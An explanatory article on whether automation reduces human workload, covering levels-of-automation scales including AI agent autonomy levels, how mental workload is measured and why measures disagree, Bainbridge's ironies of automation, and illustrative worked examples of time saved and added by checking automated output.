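# Does more automation reduce the human workload? Levels of autonomy, mental effort and automation bias

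## Levels of automation, mental workload and the three assumptions

Automation means giving a machine all or part of a task that a person used to do or could have done. Examples include autopilots, infusion pumps and programs that write other programs. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have long examined how automation affects the person who remains responsible for the result. They ask how hard that person works, how well the person and the machine perform together, and whether the person notices when the machine goes wrong.

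Suppose a programmer who used to write code now gives the job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or browser. The agent reads the files, writes the changes and runs the tests. The programmer describes the job, approves some of the agent's actions and reads code it wrote. Does the programmer now have less to do?

Most developers in one survey said coding agents had reduced their workload, but many also found supervising the agents demanding. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents agreed with this and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written ranked highest, at 59%. A job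 can shrink overall and still contain hard work, so the 83% figure alone would mislead a designer. The respondents were also volunteers, and their opinions about their own effort may miss something. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) had 20 novice programmers read short pieces of Java code with and without an AI chatbot. Throughout, they also pressed a button whenever a small motor vibrated against the shoulder or arm, a secondary task used to measure how much mental capacity the main task leaves over. They reacted 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot available, which suggests that they had less capacity to spare, but their ratings on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that scores the workload of a task on six scales, did not change. This evidence is limited because the study had only 20 students, used snippets of at most about 70 lines, and tested a chatbot that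 explains code rather than an agent that writes it.

In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effort developers save in generating code may shift to supplying context, prompting again, and reviewing and integrating the output. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to go through results line by line because they were accountable for them, and said that AI "hasn't eased my cognitive load".

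The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had earlier made the opposite complaint, describing a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". So automation can apparently leave one person overstretched and another idle. To find out when each happens, researchers first need a way to tell whether one system is more automated than another.

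### From ten levels to four stages

Most later scales descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which set out ten levels at which an operator and a computer could share control of a remotely operated undersea vehicle's manipulators and sensors. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a set of options; higher still, it picks one and acts if the person approves; above that, it acts unless the person vetoes the choice in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts alone. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than expected.

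The ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision, so they are of little use for describing a machine that decides nothing, such as a sensor display that highlights the readings worth looking at. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor that highlights a patient's abnormal symptoms automates the first stage, software that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis automates the second, software that recommends a treatment automates the third, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates the fourth.

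Each stage has its own levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level at one stage does not determine the level at the next. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to the physician. It could also leave the diagnosis to the physician and then automate the choice of treatment.

How to divide a task into stages is partly a matter of choice. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided control tasks into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Their scheme separates generating options from selecting one, which the four-stage model groups together as choosing an action.

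### Degree of automation

Stages and levels give two dimensions, and the question "does more automation reduce workload?" needs one. The usual solution is the *degree of automation*, which ranks systems by how late a stage of the task they reach and how much they do at each stage. It rests on three postulates, each of which holds only if everything else about the two systems is equal:

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
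2. A later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that a combination of higher levels and a greater number of automated stages is more automation.

Under the first postulate, software that names a single diagnosis ranks above software that lists five candidates. Software that also recommends a treatment ranks above both.

The ranking is ordinal, meaning it gives an order but no distances, so it cannot show that one system is twice as automated as another or that two steps up the ranking are equally large. For the same reason, it cannot settle some comparisons. Suppose system A produces a diagnosis by itself and leaves the treatment to the physician, while system B leaves the diagnosis to the physician and then offers a list of possible treatments. A works at an earlier stage than B but at a higher level. Deciding which is more automated would require knowing how many levels at one stage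 are worth a step to the next, and no existing scale provides that conversion. Experimenters avoid the problem by comparing only systems where one clearly dominates the other, but engineers choosing between real products may not be able to do so.

A more basic dispute is whether such models describe real work at all. Replying to a critique by David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not capture what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fit poorly with real-life observations. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach, arguing that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The objection weakens the models' predictions more than their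 ranking of systems, since one can accept that system B does more than system A without knowing how this will affect the operator.

### Levels for cars and for AI agents

Outside the laboratory, people mostly encounter simpler scales with a single series of numbered levels. The best known is J3016, the standard for driving automation from the engineering body SAE. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its conditions, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. The step from level 2 to level 3 is the interesting one for workload, because a level 2 car takes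 over the physical work of driving but leaves all of the monitoring to the driver.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, for instance by summarising a document | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks, can take over at any time |
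| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, including getting round obstacles | Reads the activity log, can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues use *autonomy* to mean the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use the word for an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. The first sense is the useful one for questions about workload, because a very capable agent that must ask before each step will keep its user busy. Autonomy is also not quite the same as degree of automation. A program that runs calculations unsupervised in the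 background all day has high autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense, yet it may never reach the stage of choosing an action.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, already uses the five roles and attaches stricter governance to the higher levels. However, the roles can be hard to apply to one's own work. When Wu and colleagues tried them as answer options in a pilot of their survey, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers instead used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

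### Workload, awareness, trust and bias

The scales describe the machine and the division of labour. A separate set of terms describes the person.

*Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental resources that a task takes up. A driver who stops talking mid-conversation at a busy junction has no resources to spare for the conversation. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. Low workload does not guarantee situation awareness. For example, a pilot can lose track of the altitude while the autopilot flies, without feeling any strain.

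*Trust* is an attitude, namely a person's belief that the automation will do its job, whereas *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the automation's output or leaving the task to it. The two often go together, but a nurse who has doubts about an infusion pump may still leave it running because other patients need attention. Experimenters therefore cannot infer people's trust from their behaviour alone.

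*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. A plant operator who ignores the gauges even though the alarm regularly misses faults is complacent. Someone who never rechecks a pocket calculator's sums is not, because calculators are almost never wrong. *Automation bias* refers to two kinds of error people make when they rely on automation. A physician makes a commission error by prescribing the wrong drug because the software recommended it, and an omission error by overlooking a dangerous drug interaction because the software gave no alert.

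### The three assumptions

According to a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, designers often introduce automation to reduce workload and improve performance, but it does not always do so. The standard permits automating a function only where system performance improves without a loss of human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. The designers' two expectations, and a third that they seldom state, can be phrased as claims that an experiment could refute.

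The first assumption is that mental workload falls as the degree of automation rises. It is wrong if using the more automated of two systems takes as much mental effort as using the other, or more.

The second assumption is that the joint performance of person and machine rises with the degree of automation. Testing this requires separating two kinds of performance. *Routine performance* is how well the two do together while the automation works properly, and *return-to-manual performance* is how well the person does the task after the automation has failed. A system could improve the first and worsen the second. Researchers use the term *lumberjack effect* for the claim that more automation generally helps more when it works and harms more when it fails. The name refers to a taller tree having farther to fall.

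The third assumption is that trust and automation bias stay constant as the degree of automation rises. Designers make this assumption, usually without noticing, when they count on users to check a new version as carefully as the old one. An experimenter can test it by planting wrong outputs in systems with different degrees of automation and counting how many of those outputs people accept. A change in trust would refute the assumption as stated but might do no harm, since it is reasonable to trust a more reliable machine more. It would be worrying if people became more willing to accept wrong output.

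Of the three assumptions, the first has the strongest argument before any data are considered. If the task stays the same and the machine does more of it, the person must have less to do, almost by definition. Proponents of the degree-of-automation ranking make this argument, and say it holds at least where the automation is well designed and does not add demanding new tasks, such as engaging and monitoring it. They also expect people to spend the freed capacity on other work, which may raise output but reduce their awareness of what the automation is doing. Feng and colleagues make a related case for their level 4, where the agent's own decisions can relieve users of excessive cognitive load in jobs with many low-stakes choices. One open question they list for this level is how to keep users from approving requests without thought.

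The proviso matters because the argument from definition concerns the load of the automated task, while the first assumption concerns the load of the person, who may have taken on other tasks in the meantime. For the programmer with the agent, the automated task is writing code, and that part of the work has almost certainly shrunk. But the programmer now also has to explain the job to the agent, follow its changes across many files and rule on its requests, and no definition determines how much work this adds.

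## How mental workload is measured and why the measures disagree

To tell whether an AI agent removes more work than it adds, researchers need to measure mental workload, but no instrument measures it directly. Instead, they ask people how demanding a task was, give them a second task and see how well they manage it, or record bodily signals such as heart rate and pupil size. The results often conflict, so a designer who looks at only one kind may wrongly conclude that automation reduced the workload.

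Measures of mental workload disagree partly because researchers define the term differently. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that counted 68 definitions. Some equate workload with the demands of the task, others with the effort a person makes. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (2026), a review of bodily measures, distinguishes demand from effort because a disengaged operator may put little effort into a very demanding task. In that case, a measure of demand would be high and a measure of effort low, and both would be correct.

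### Ratings and the NASA-TLX

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, which came out of aviation research in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, started from ten factors that might contribute to workload and tested them in 16 experiments. The finished questionnaire has six scales:

- *Mental demand*: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
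- *Physical demand*: how much pushing, pulling, turning and other bodily activity it required.
- *Temporal demand*: how much time pressure the person felt.
- *Performance*: how successful the person thinks they were.
- *Effort*: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well.
- *Frustration*: how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt, as opposed to content and relaxed.

People mark each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high number always means more load. The order of the performance line has confused some people, according to NASA's manual for the computerised version.

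The original procedure also has a weighting step. The six scales form 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score is then:

weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain mean of the six ratings, called the unweighted or raw score. The choice can reverse a result, as in this invented example of an operator who rates the same job done by hand and with automation.

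| Scale | Weight | Manual | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Temporal demand | 2 | 65 | 40 | −25 |
| Performance | 1 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Frustration | 4 | 35 | 55 | +20 |
| **Unweighted score** | | 46.7 | 42.5 | −4.2 |
| **Weighted score** | | 52 | 54 | +2 |

The manual ratings add up to 280 and the automated ones to 255, and dividing by six gives the unweighted scores. For the weighted scores, each rating is multiplied by its weight. The products add up to 780 for manual and 810 for automated, and dividing by 15 gives 52 and 54. So with the same ratings, automation lowered the unweighted workload score and raised the weighted one.

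The large drop in physical demand lowers the unweighted mean but doesn't affect the weighted score, because the operator never picked physical demand from a pair. Frustration has a weight of 4, so its rise exactly cancels the improvements in time pressure and effort, and the small rises in mental demand and performance raise the weighted score. A designer would learn more from the separate rows than from either total, because they show that the automation reduced time pressure and physical work but left the operator thinking slightly harder and much more frustrated. Whenever a machine takes over the carrying-out stage of a task, the fall in physical demand could similarly lower the unweighted score even if the mental work stays the same.

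Real data can also show a gap of this kind. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), people rated a chart-reading task. In the group that did the full procedure, their ratings averaged 51.81 unweighted and 65.29 weighted. This group gave more weight to mental and temporal demand than to the other scales. It had only seven people, so the size of the gap means little.

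Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo want to keep them because they show which sources of load matter to each person, though the full questionnaire frustrated people more than the short one and took a median of 156 seconds instead of 81. Babaei and colleagues consider the weighting obsolete. They point out that someone who ranks the scales consistently must give the top one exactly a third of the total weight and the bottom one nothing, whatever they feel. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two scores and concluded that "you can take your pick", since the unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

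In comparisons of automation, it is also unclear which weights to use. NASA's manual calls for a new set for each distinctly different task but allows one set for different versions of the same task, and supervising a machine could be seen as either a different task from doing the job by hand or a version of it. If each condition has its own weights, the score can change even if the ratings don't. Readers often cannot tell whether a reported score is weighted. In a sample of 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Babaei and colleagues found two that reported using weights and 14 that reported leaving them out. Most of the others did not give enough detail to tell.

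Things other than the task also affect ratings. Hart notes that people are influenced by what they did just before, and that they fit the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment, so the hardest task gets a high number even if it isn't very hard. The scores have no fixed meaning. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups who did nothing but wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. They also cite evidence that ratings follow workload along an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more load than a score of 60. Hart thought researchers were still a long way from establishing a "redline", a score above which workload is too high.

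Ratings can also miss differences that researchers expect to find. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type online with a single key while the screen highlighted groups of letters in turn, for one second each in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People in the hard version needed about twice as many steps per character (11.81 against 5.64). Yet their unweighted workload score averaged 48, against 52 in the easy version, and the difference was not statistically significant. Babaei and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for such tasks.

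The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because each person typed at only one speed and so had nothing to compare it with. Also, since the steps in the hard version took half as long, the averages imply a typing speed of about two words a minute in both versions. The two groups may have given similar ratings because they got about as much done.

Finally, people normally give only one set of ratings after a task or a segment of it, and nobody knows how far that set reflects the worst moment, the average or the total workload. This matters for automation because an hour of quiet monitoring with two minutes of alarm may get the same score as an hour of steady, moderate work. NASA's manual suggests replaying a video of the session and stopping it after each segment for ratings, and reports that such ratings correlated highly with ones given at the time.

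### Secondary tasks and the detection response task

Researchers who use secondary tasks assume that people told to put the main task first will give the second one only their remaining capacity. Poor results on the second task then indicate a demanding main task. Researchers score reaction times, misses or errors, preferably against the same person's results when doing only the second task. White and colleagues used the vibrating motor in their study for a secondary task.

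Driving researchers measure workload with a standard test called the *detection response task*. A light, sound or vibration comes every three to five seconds, and the driver responds to each one. Researchers record the average reaction time and the share of signals the driver caught. They can therefore follow workload throughout a drive, which they can't do with a questionnaire at the end. However, they have to average several responses because single reaction times vary so much.

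Slower responses, for example to a vibration, normally count as a sign of higher workload. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites recent research suggesting that workload that is too low can also slow responses. A driver with hardly anything to do may stop paying attention and so be slow to notice the vibration.

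Suppose a driver responds in 400 milliseconds when steering by hand and in 550 when the car steers itself. The slower response could mean that the driver is straining to supervise the car or has stopped supervising it. The driver needs less to do in the first case and more in the second, so a designer who guesses wrong will make the problem worse.

Vasta and Biondi therefore advise against using the task without ratings or physiological measures, and their own pooled results on partly automated cars differ by type of measure. Ratings alone may not distinguish boredom from overload, because boredom can itself be tiring. According to Hart, people can report extremely high workload from an apparently undemanding vigilance task, in which they watch for rare events. A bored driver could thus respond slowly and give a high rating, just as an overloaded one would. Examining time pressure and frustration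 separately, or recording where the driver looked, might help to tell the two apart.

The choice of secondary task also matters. According to one influential theory, people have several pools of mental resources, and tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. Drivers can listen to directions more easily than they can read them, because reading and driving both need the eyes. So if automation relieves an operator's eyes but leaves the same decisions to make, a visual secondary task should show a bigger benefit than one based on sound or touch. Practice, skill at multitasking and interest in the main task also affect the results. Because the secondary task adds work, researchers need to check that it doesn't disturb the main task.

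### Signals from the heart, eyes, skin and brain

Physiological measures are attractive for real workplaces because they don't interrupt the work or require people to answer questions. The table shows how each signal is usually interpreted, mostly following Vasta and Biondi, and gives common examples of what else can change it.

| Signal | What the equipment records | Usual sign of higher workload | What else can change it |
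|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Faster | Physical effort, anxiety |
| Heart rate variability | Differences between successive gaps between beats | Less variation | Breathing, posture, fitness |
| Pupil size | Diameter, from an eye tracker | Larger | Brightness of the screen or room |
| Blinks | Blinks per minute | More frequent, though findings conflict | Tiredness, reading, dry air |
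| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweat | Higher | Heat, excitement |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp, split into frequency bands | More power in the theta band | Fatigue, muscle movement |
| Evoked response | The EEG response to an occasional odd sound | Smaller | Drowsiness, loss of interest in the sounds |
| Near-infrared measurement (fNIRS) | Blood flow in the outer brain, using light through the skull | More blood flow | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp |

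Researchers have to make several choices to turn these signals into scores. A common way to score heart rate variability is to take the differences between successive gaps between heartbeats, square them, average the squares and take the square root. Gaps of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds differ by 50 and 60, which gives a score of about 55 milliseconds. To measure the evoked response, researchers play a series of identical sounds with a rare different one. A large response to the odd sound suggests that the person had attention to spare. The logic is the same as for a secondary task, but the person doesn't have to react.

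The signals also differ in speed. An eye tracker can measure the pupil dozens of times a second. Heart rate variability has to be calculated over a run of beats, evoked responses have to be averaged over many sounds, and blood flow lags seconds behind the brain activity that causes it. Even a fast signal can be ambiguous, because a pupil that widens for half a second may be responding to a hard decision or to a darker part of the screen.

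The usual interpretations of workload measures can be uncertain, including those based on blinking. Vasta and Biondi treat more blinking as a sign of higher workload, but in one simulator study they include, drivers blinked more with partial automation yet rated their workload higher when driving manually.

Recent reviews are cautiously positive about these signals. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) examined studies done at work or in similar conditions and favoured heart measures, which are fairly cheap and unobtrusive. It describes them as robust when combined with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, which supports using the two together more than relying on a heart monitor alone.

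The studies covered by the 2026 review of non-invasive measures defined workload in different ways, including the difficulty of a memory test, the complexity of an operation, questionnaire scores and error rates. A signal that "detects workload" may therefore track task difficulty in one study and people's questionnaire answers in another, which is a reason for caution about any overall conclusion.

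### How the measures come apart

An experiment with a robot arm illustrates the problem well because it used all three kinds of measure at once. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people steer an arm in another room along a curve shown on a screen, keeping pace with a marker that travelled along it. The computer blended each person's input with that of an accurate automatic controller:

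position sent to the arm = γ × controller's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

The number γ sets the robot's share of control. If the controller aims at a height of 10 cm and the person at 15 cm, the arm goes to 14 cm when γ is 0.2 and to 11 cm when γ is 0.8. The main analysis compared these two settings.

While steering, the participants also tapped a rhythm from memory, and their tapping error served as the secondary measure. An eye tracker recorded their pupils, and they filled in the NASA-TLX after every five ten-second trials. With more autonomy, the average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 cm, and the unweighted NASA-TLX score also fell clearly. The tapping error fell from 7.5% to 5.5% for short intervals and from 8.1% to 6.8% for long ones, but neither change was statistically significant. The pupil index hardly changed.

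Participants felt that the robot lowered their workload, but the tapping result neither confirms nor contradicts this. Tapping errors fell, as expected, but varied so much between people that a study of 24 could easily miss a modest improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest that interest may also have played a part, because participants repeatedly described accurate tracking under high autonomy as "more manageable and interesting". People who enjoy a task more may put the mental capacity freed by the robot back into it, and these participants had been told to put tracking first. The workload ratings are also hard to interpret, because the robot more than halved the tracking error, and people who see themselves doing well may feel less loaded for that reason alone.

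The pupil result is the hardest to reconcile with a large drop in effort, although the index is only an indirect estimate, calculated from the balance of slow and fast changes in pupil size. In a second experiment, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, had another 24 people move the arm between targets. Self-rated load again generally fell as autonomy rose, but it did not clearly differ between no autonomy and medium autonomy for the easiest set of targets, or between medium and high autonomy for the harder sets. The researchers had to discard the pupil data because the eye tracker was badly calibrated, so the experiment did not help to resolve the disagreement between the measures.

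Hancock and Matthews (2019) call it an *association* when two measures move together, an *insensitivity* when one changes and the other doesn't, and a *dissociation* when they move in opposite directions. Many researchers use "dissociation" loosely for both kinds of disagreement. The robot study found an insensitivity. White and colleagues also found one, but with the measures' roles reversed, as their programmers reacted more slowly with the chatbot while their ratings stayed the same. The distinction matters because an insensitivity may only mean that a study was too small or an instrument too crude, whereas opposite movements need some other explanation.

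One explanation is that people adjust how hard they try. Yeh and Wickens argued in 1988 that when people put more effort into a task, they perform better but also rate their workload higher. Anyone who judged workload from performance alone would think the task had become easier. An operator can also keep up with a harder task by putting in more effort, so performance looks normal until the operator gets tired or another demand arrives.

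A more basic reason for the disagreement may be that mental workload is not a single quantity. If it were, different instruments should roughly agree, as thermometers do. Babaei and colleagues review work by Gerald Matthews and others in which each measure was reliable and responded to changes in a task, yet the measures did not agree with one another. They take this as a sign that "mental workload" may only be a label for whatever a given scale measures. Alternatively, workload may be real but have several dimensions, with each measure picking up some of them.

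Their evidence on this point is modest. In their typing experiment, the NASA-TLX correlated only weakly (0.23) with a second questionnaire, but that questionnaire asks about 17 separate resources, including some, such as speech and face recognition, that typing with one key hardly uses. On either view, though, a researcher who finds lower ratings should report lower *rated* workload and not assume the person has more spare capacity.

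### What a sound study records

A study that tests whether automation lowers workload should have the same people use both systems, in varied order, so that each person can compare them. It should report all six NASA-TLX ratings, because total scores alone would not have shown the rise in frustration in the invented example. It should also state the exact version of the questionnaire, whether the score is weighted, and whether one set of weights covers both systems.

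A study also needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on opinion. If that measure is a secondary task, the researchers should record how people do on each task alone and on both together. Pan and colleagues did part of this by comparing tracking with and without the tapping, and found no clear difference. If the measure is a physiological signal, the researchers need a resting baseline for each person and a record of light, movement and lost data. Since every method has drawbacks, some teams use many at once. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) combined brain, body and eye measures while 14 airline pilots flew a simulated 60-minute task.

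Researchers should also record performance on the main task and what people did with any time the automation freed. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the job became lighter, the operator stopped paying attention to it, or the operator filled the freed time with other work. They should take measurements throughout the session, including when the automation needs help, because an average over a long quiet period can hide a short overload. They should also say in advance which measure will decide the question, because with six scales, two ways of scoring them and several body signals, at least one measure is likely to change by chance.

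Few studies come close to this. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (2025) reviewed 46 studies of people working beside robots. More than half of the studies used the NASA-TLX, while five used eye tracking, two measured blood flow in the brain, one recorded EEG and one recorded heart rate variability.

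## How automation removes some work and creates other work

When a person hands a task to a machine, they spend less effort doing the task but take on new work. They have to tell the machine what to do, watch it run, check what it produces, correct its mistakes and take over when it stops. Whether they end up with less work overall depends on how long these new tasks take and how demanding they are.

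### An account in minutes

Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to write an insurance report by hand, and a program now writes it instead. The clerk spends 4 minutes giving instructions and 8 minutes checking each draft. One draft in five contains an error that takes 25 minutes to repair. The average cost of a report in the clerk's time is then:

instruction + checking + (error rate × repair time) = 4 + 8 + (0.2 × 25) = 17 minutes

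The clerk saves 13 minutes per report, but this saving depends on how long checking takes and how often the program makes errors. If checking takes 20 minutes and the error rate is 30%, the clerk's time per report rises to 31.5 minutes. Writing the reports by hand would then be faster, even though the program still does all the writing.

The clerk could also skip the check and spend only 4 minutes. But if each missed error later leads to 120 minutes of complaints and corrections, the average total time is 28 minutes. The clerk may not notice, because the extra 24 minutes come later and perhaps fall on a colleague.

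| Minutes per report | Instruction | Checking | Repair | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20% errors | 4 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Program, slow check, 30% errors | 4 | 20 | 7.5 | 0 | 31.5 |
| Program, no check, 20% errors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 28 |
| Program, check finds half of the errors, 20% errors | 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 12 | 26.5 |

In the last row, the clerk finds only half of the errors instead of all of them, and checking is barely better than not checking. With these numbers, a clerk who finds fewer than about 42% of the errors would do better not to check.

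The saved time may also be filled with more work. If the clerk uses it to produce more reports, output rises from 2 an hour to about 3.5, and the clerk is as busy as before. The clerk no longer writes anything, but spends 8 of every 17 minutes, almost half the time, on checking and the rest on instructions and repairs.

This account leaves out the work of monitoring the automation and taking over from it, and it treats a minute of checking as no harder than a minute of writing. Both simplifications overstate how much work automation saves.

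### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that automation can make the remaining work harder is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants that run under automatic control while an operator stands by for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected.

The first two ironies concern the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and want to remove them. The first is that the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves them the tasks that were too hard to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often gets little support for doing them.

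One of those jobs is taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge saw three difficulties with it. The first is the loss of manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice, and the extra corrections add to the workload. Since the process is usually already malfunctioning when the operator takes over, the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

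The second difficulty concerns knowledge of how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The third is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Operators in manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Suppose the clerk's program cannot finish one report in twenty, and the clerk then needs 20 minutes to work out what it has done and 30 to write the report. The average time per report rises only from 17 minutes to about 19, but when the program fails, the clerk suddenly has 50 minutes of work.

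The operator's other main job is monitoring. Bainbridge thought that people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect problems instead. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

A more serious problem, according to Bainbridge, is that operators are expected to check that the automatic controller is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and they may not know enough to do even that.

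This argument is strong where judging a result takes the same ability as producing it, but weaker where results are easy to test. For example, a driver can see that a suggested route uses a closed road without being able to work out the best route. The figure of 8 minutes for checking in the clerk's account is based on the assumption that the results are easy to test in this way.

A job that consists of monitoring can be very boring yet carry a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to practise the skills that the responsibility requires. In one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

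The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they need a person so rarely that operators get little practice at work. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that draws its evidence from other people's studies. One of these, reported by Ephrath in 1980, bears directly on the first assumption. It found that computer aiding had made a system perform worse because operators still worked out the decisions themselves, so checking the computer was extra work. This was a conference talk, so it carries limited weight, but it describes a plausible way for automation to fail. For example, a clerk who writes each report independently to check the program's version saves no work.

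### When the work arrives

Adding up the minutes of work also doesn't show when the work has to be done. The psychologist Earl Wiener studied this in airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace many of the dials. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload.

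Wiener reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a conference presentation of the findings, that workload might go up or down. Such cockpits required less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Pilots also spent less time looking out of the window in the busy airspace around an airport. Slides from GSAW (2013), a workshop on satellite ground systems, quote an earlier complaint by Wiener that some cockpit automation "creates bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them". This is usually called *clumsy automation*, which makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder.

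Suppose an autopilot saves a crew 40 minutes of steering during the cruise, when they already have enough time. Shortly before landing, air traffic control assigns a different runway, and the crew spend 3 minutes entering the new approach into the flight computer. The automation has saved them 37 minutes overall, but it has added work when they were short of time.

Wiener's study relied on pilots' opinions and experiences, and on their comparisons with aircraft they had flown before. It is therefore better evidence that automation can shift work into busy periods than of how much work it shifts. The study also does not show that older cockpits were safer. Young and Stanton cite a 1996 report in *Attention and automation* that automated flight decks are statistically safer than conventional ones.

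Automation does not always add to the workload at busy times. Bainbridge describes simulator research in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. Automation may therefore help most when there is a lot to do. In another study, pilots said that with the autopilot on they planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. The problem at busy times seems to be the wrong kind of help, such as a system that requires a long series of entries before it does anything.

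### Why watching is work

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites work by Molloy showing that people cannot simply forget about a fully automated task, because it becomes an additional monitoring task. Monitoring looks like the lightest of the new jobs, but how much effort it takes is a question for research on vigilance.

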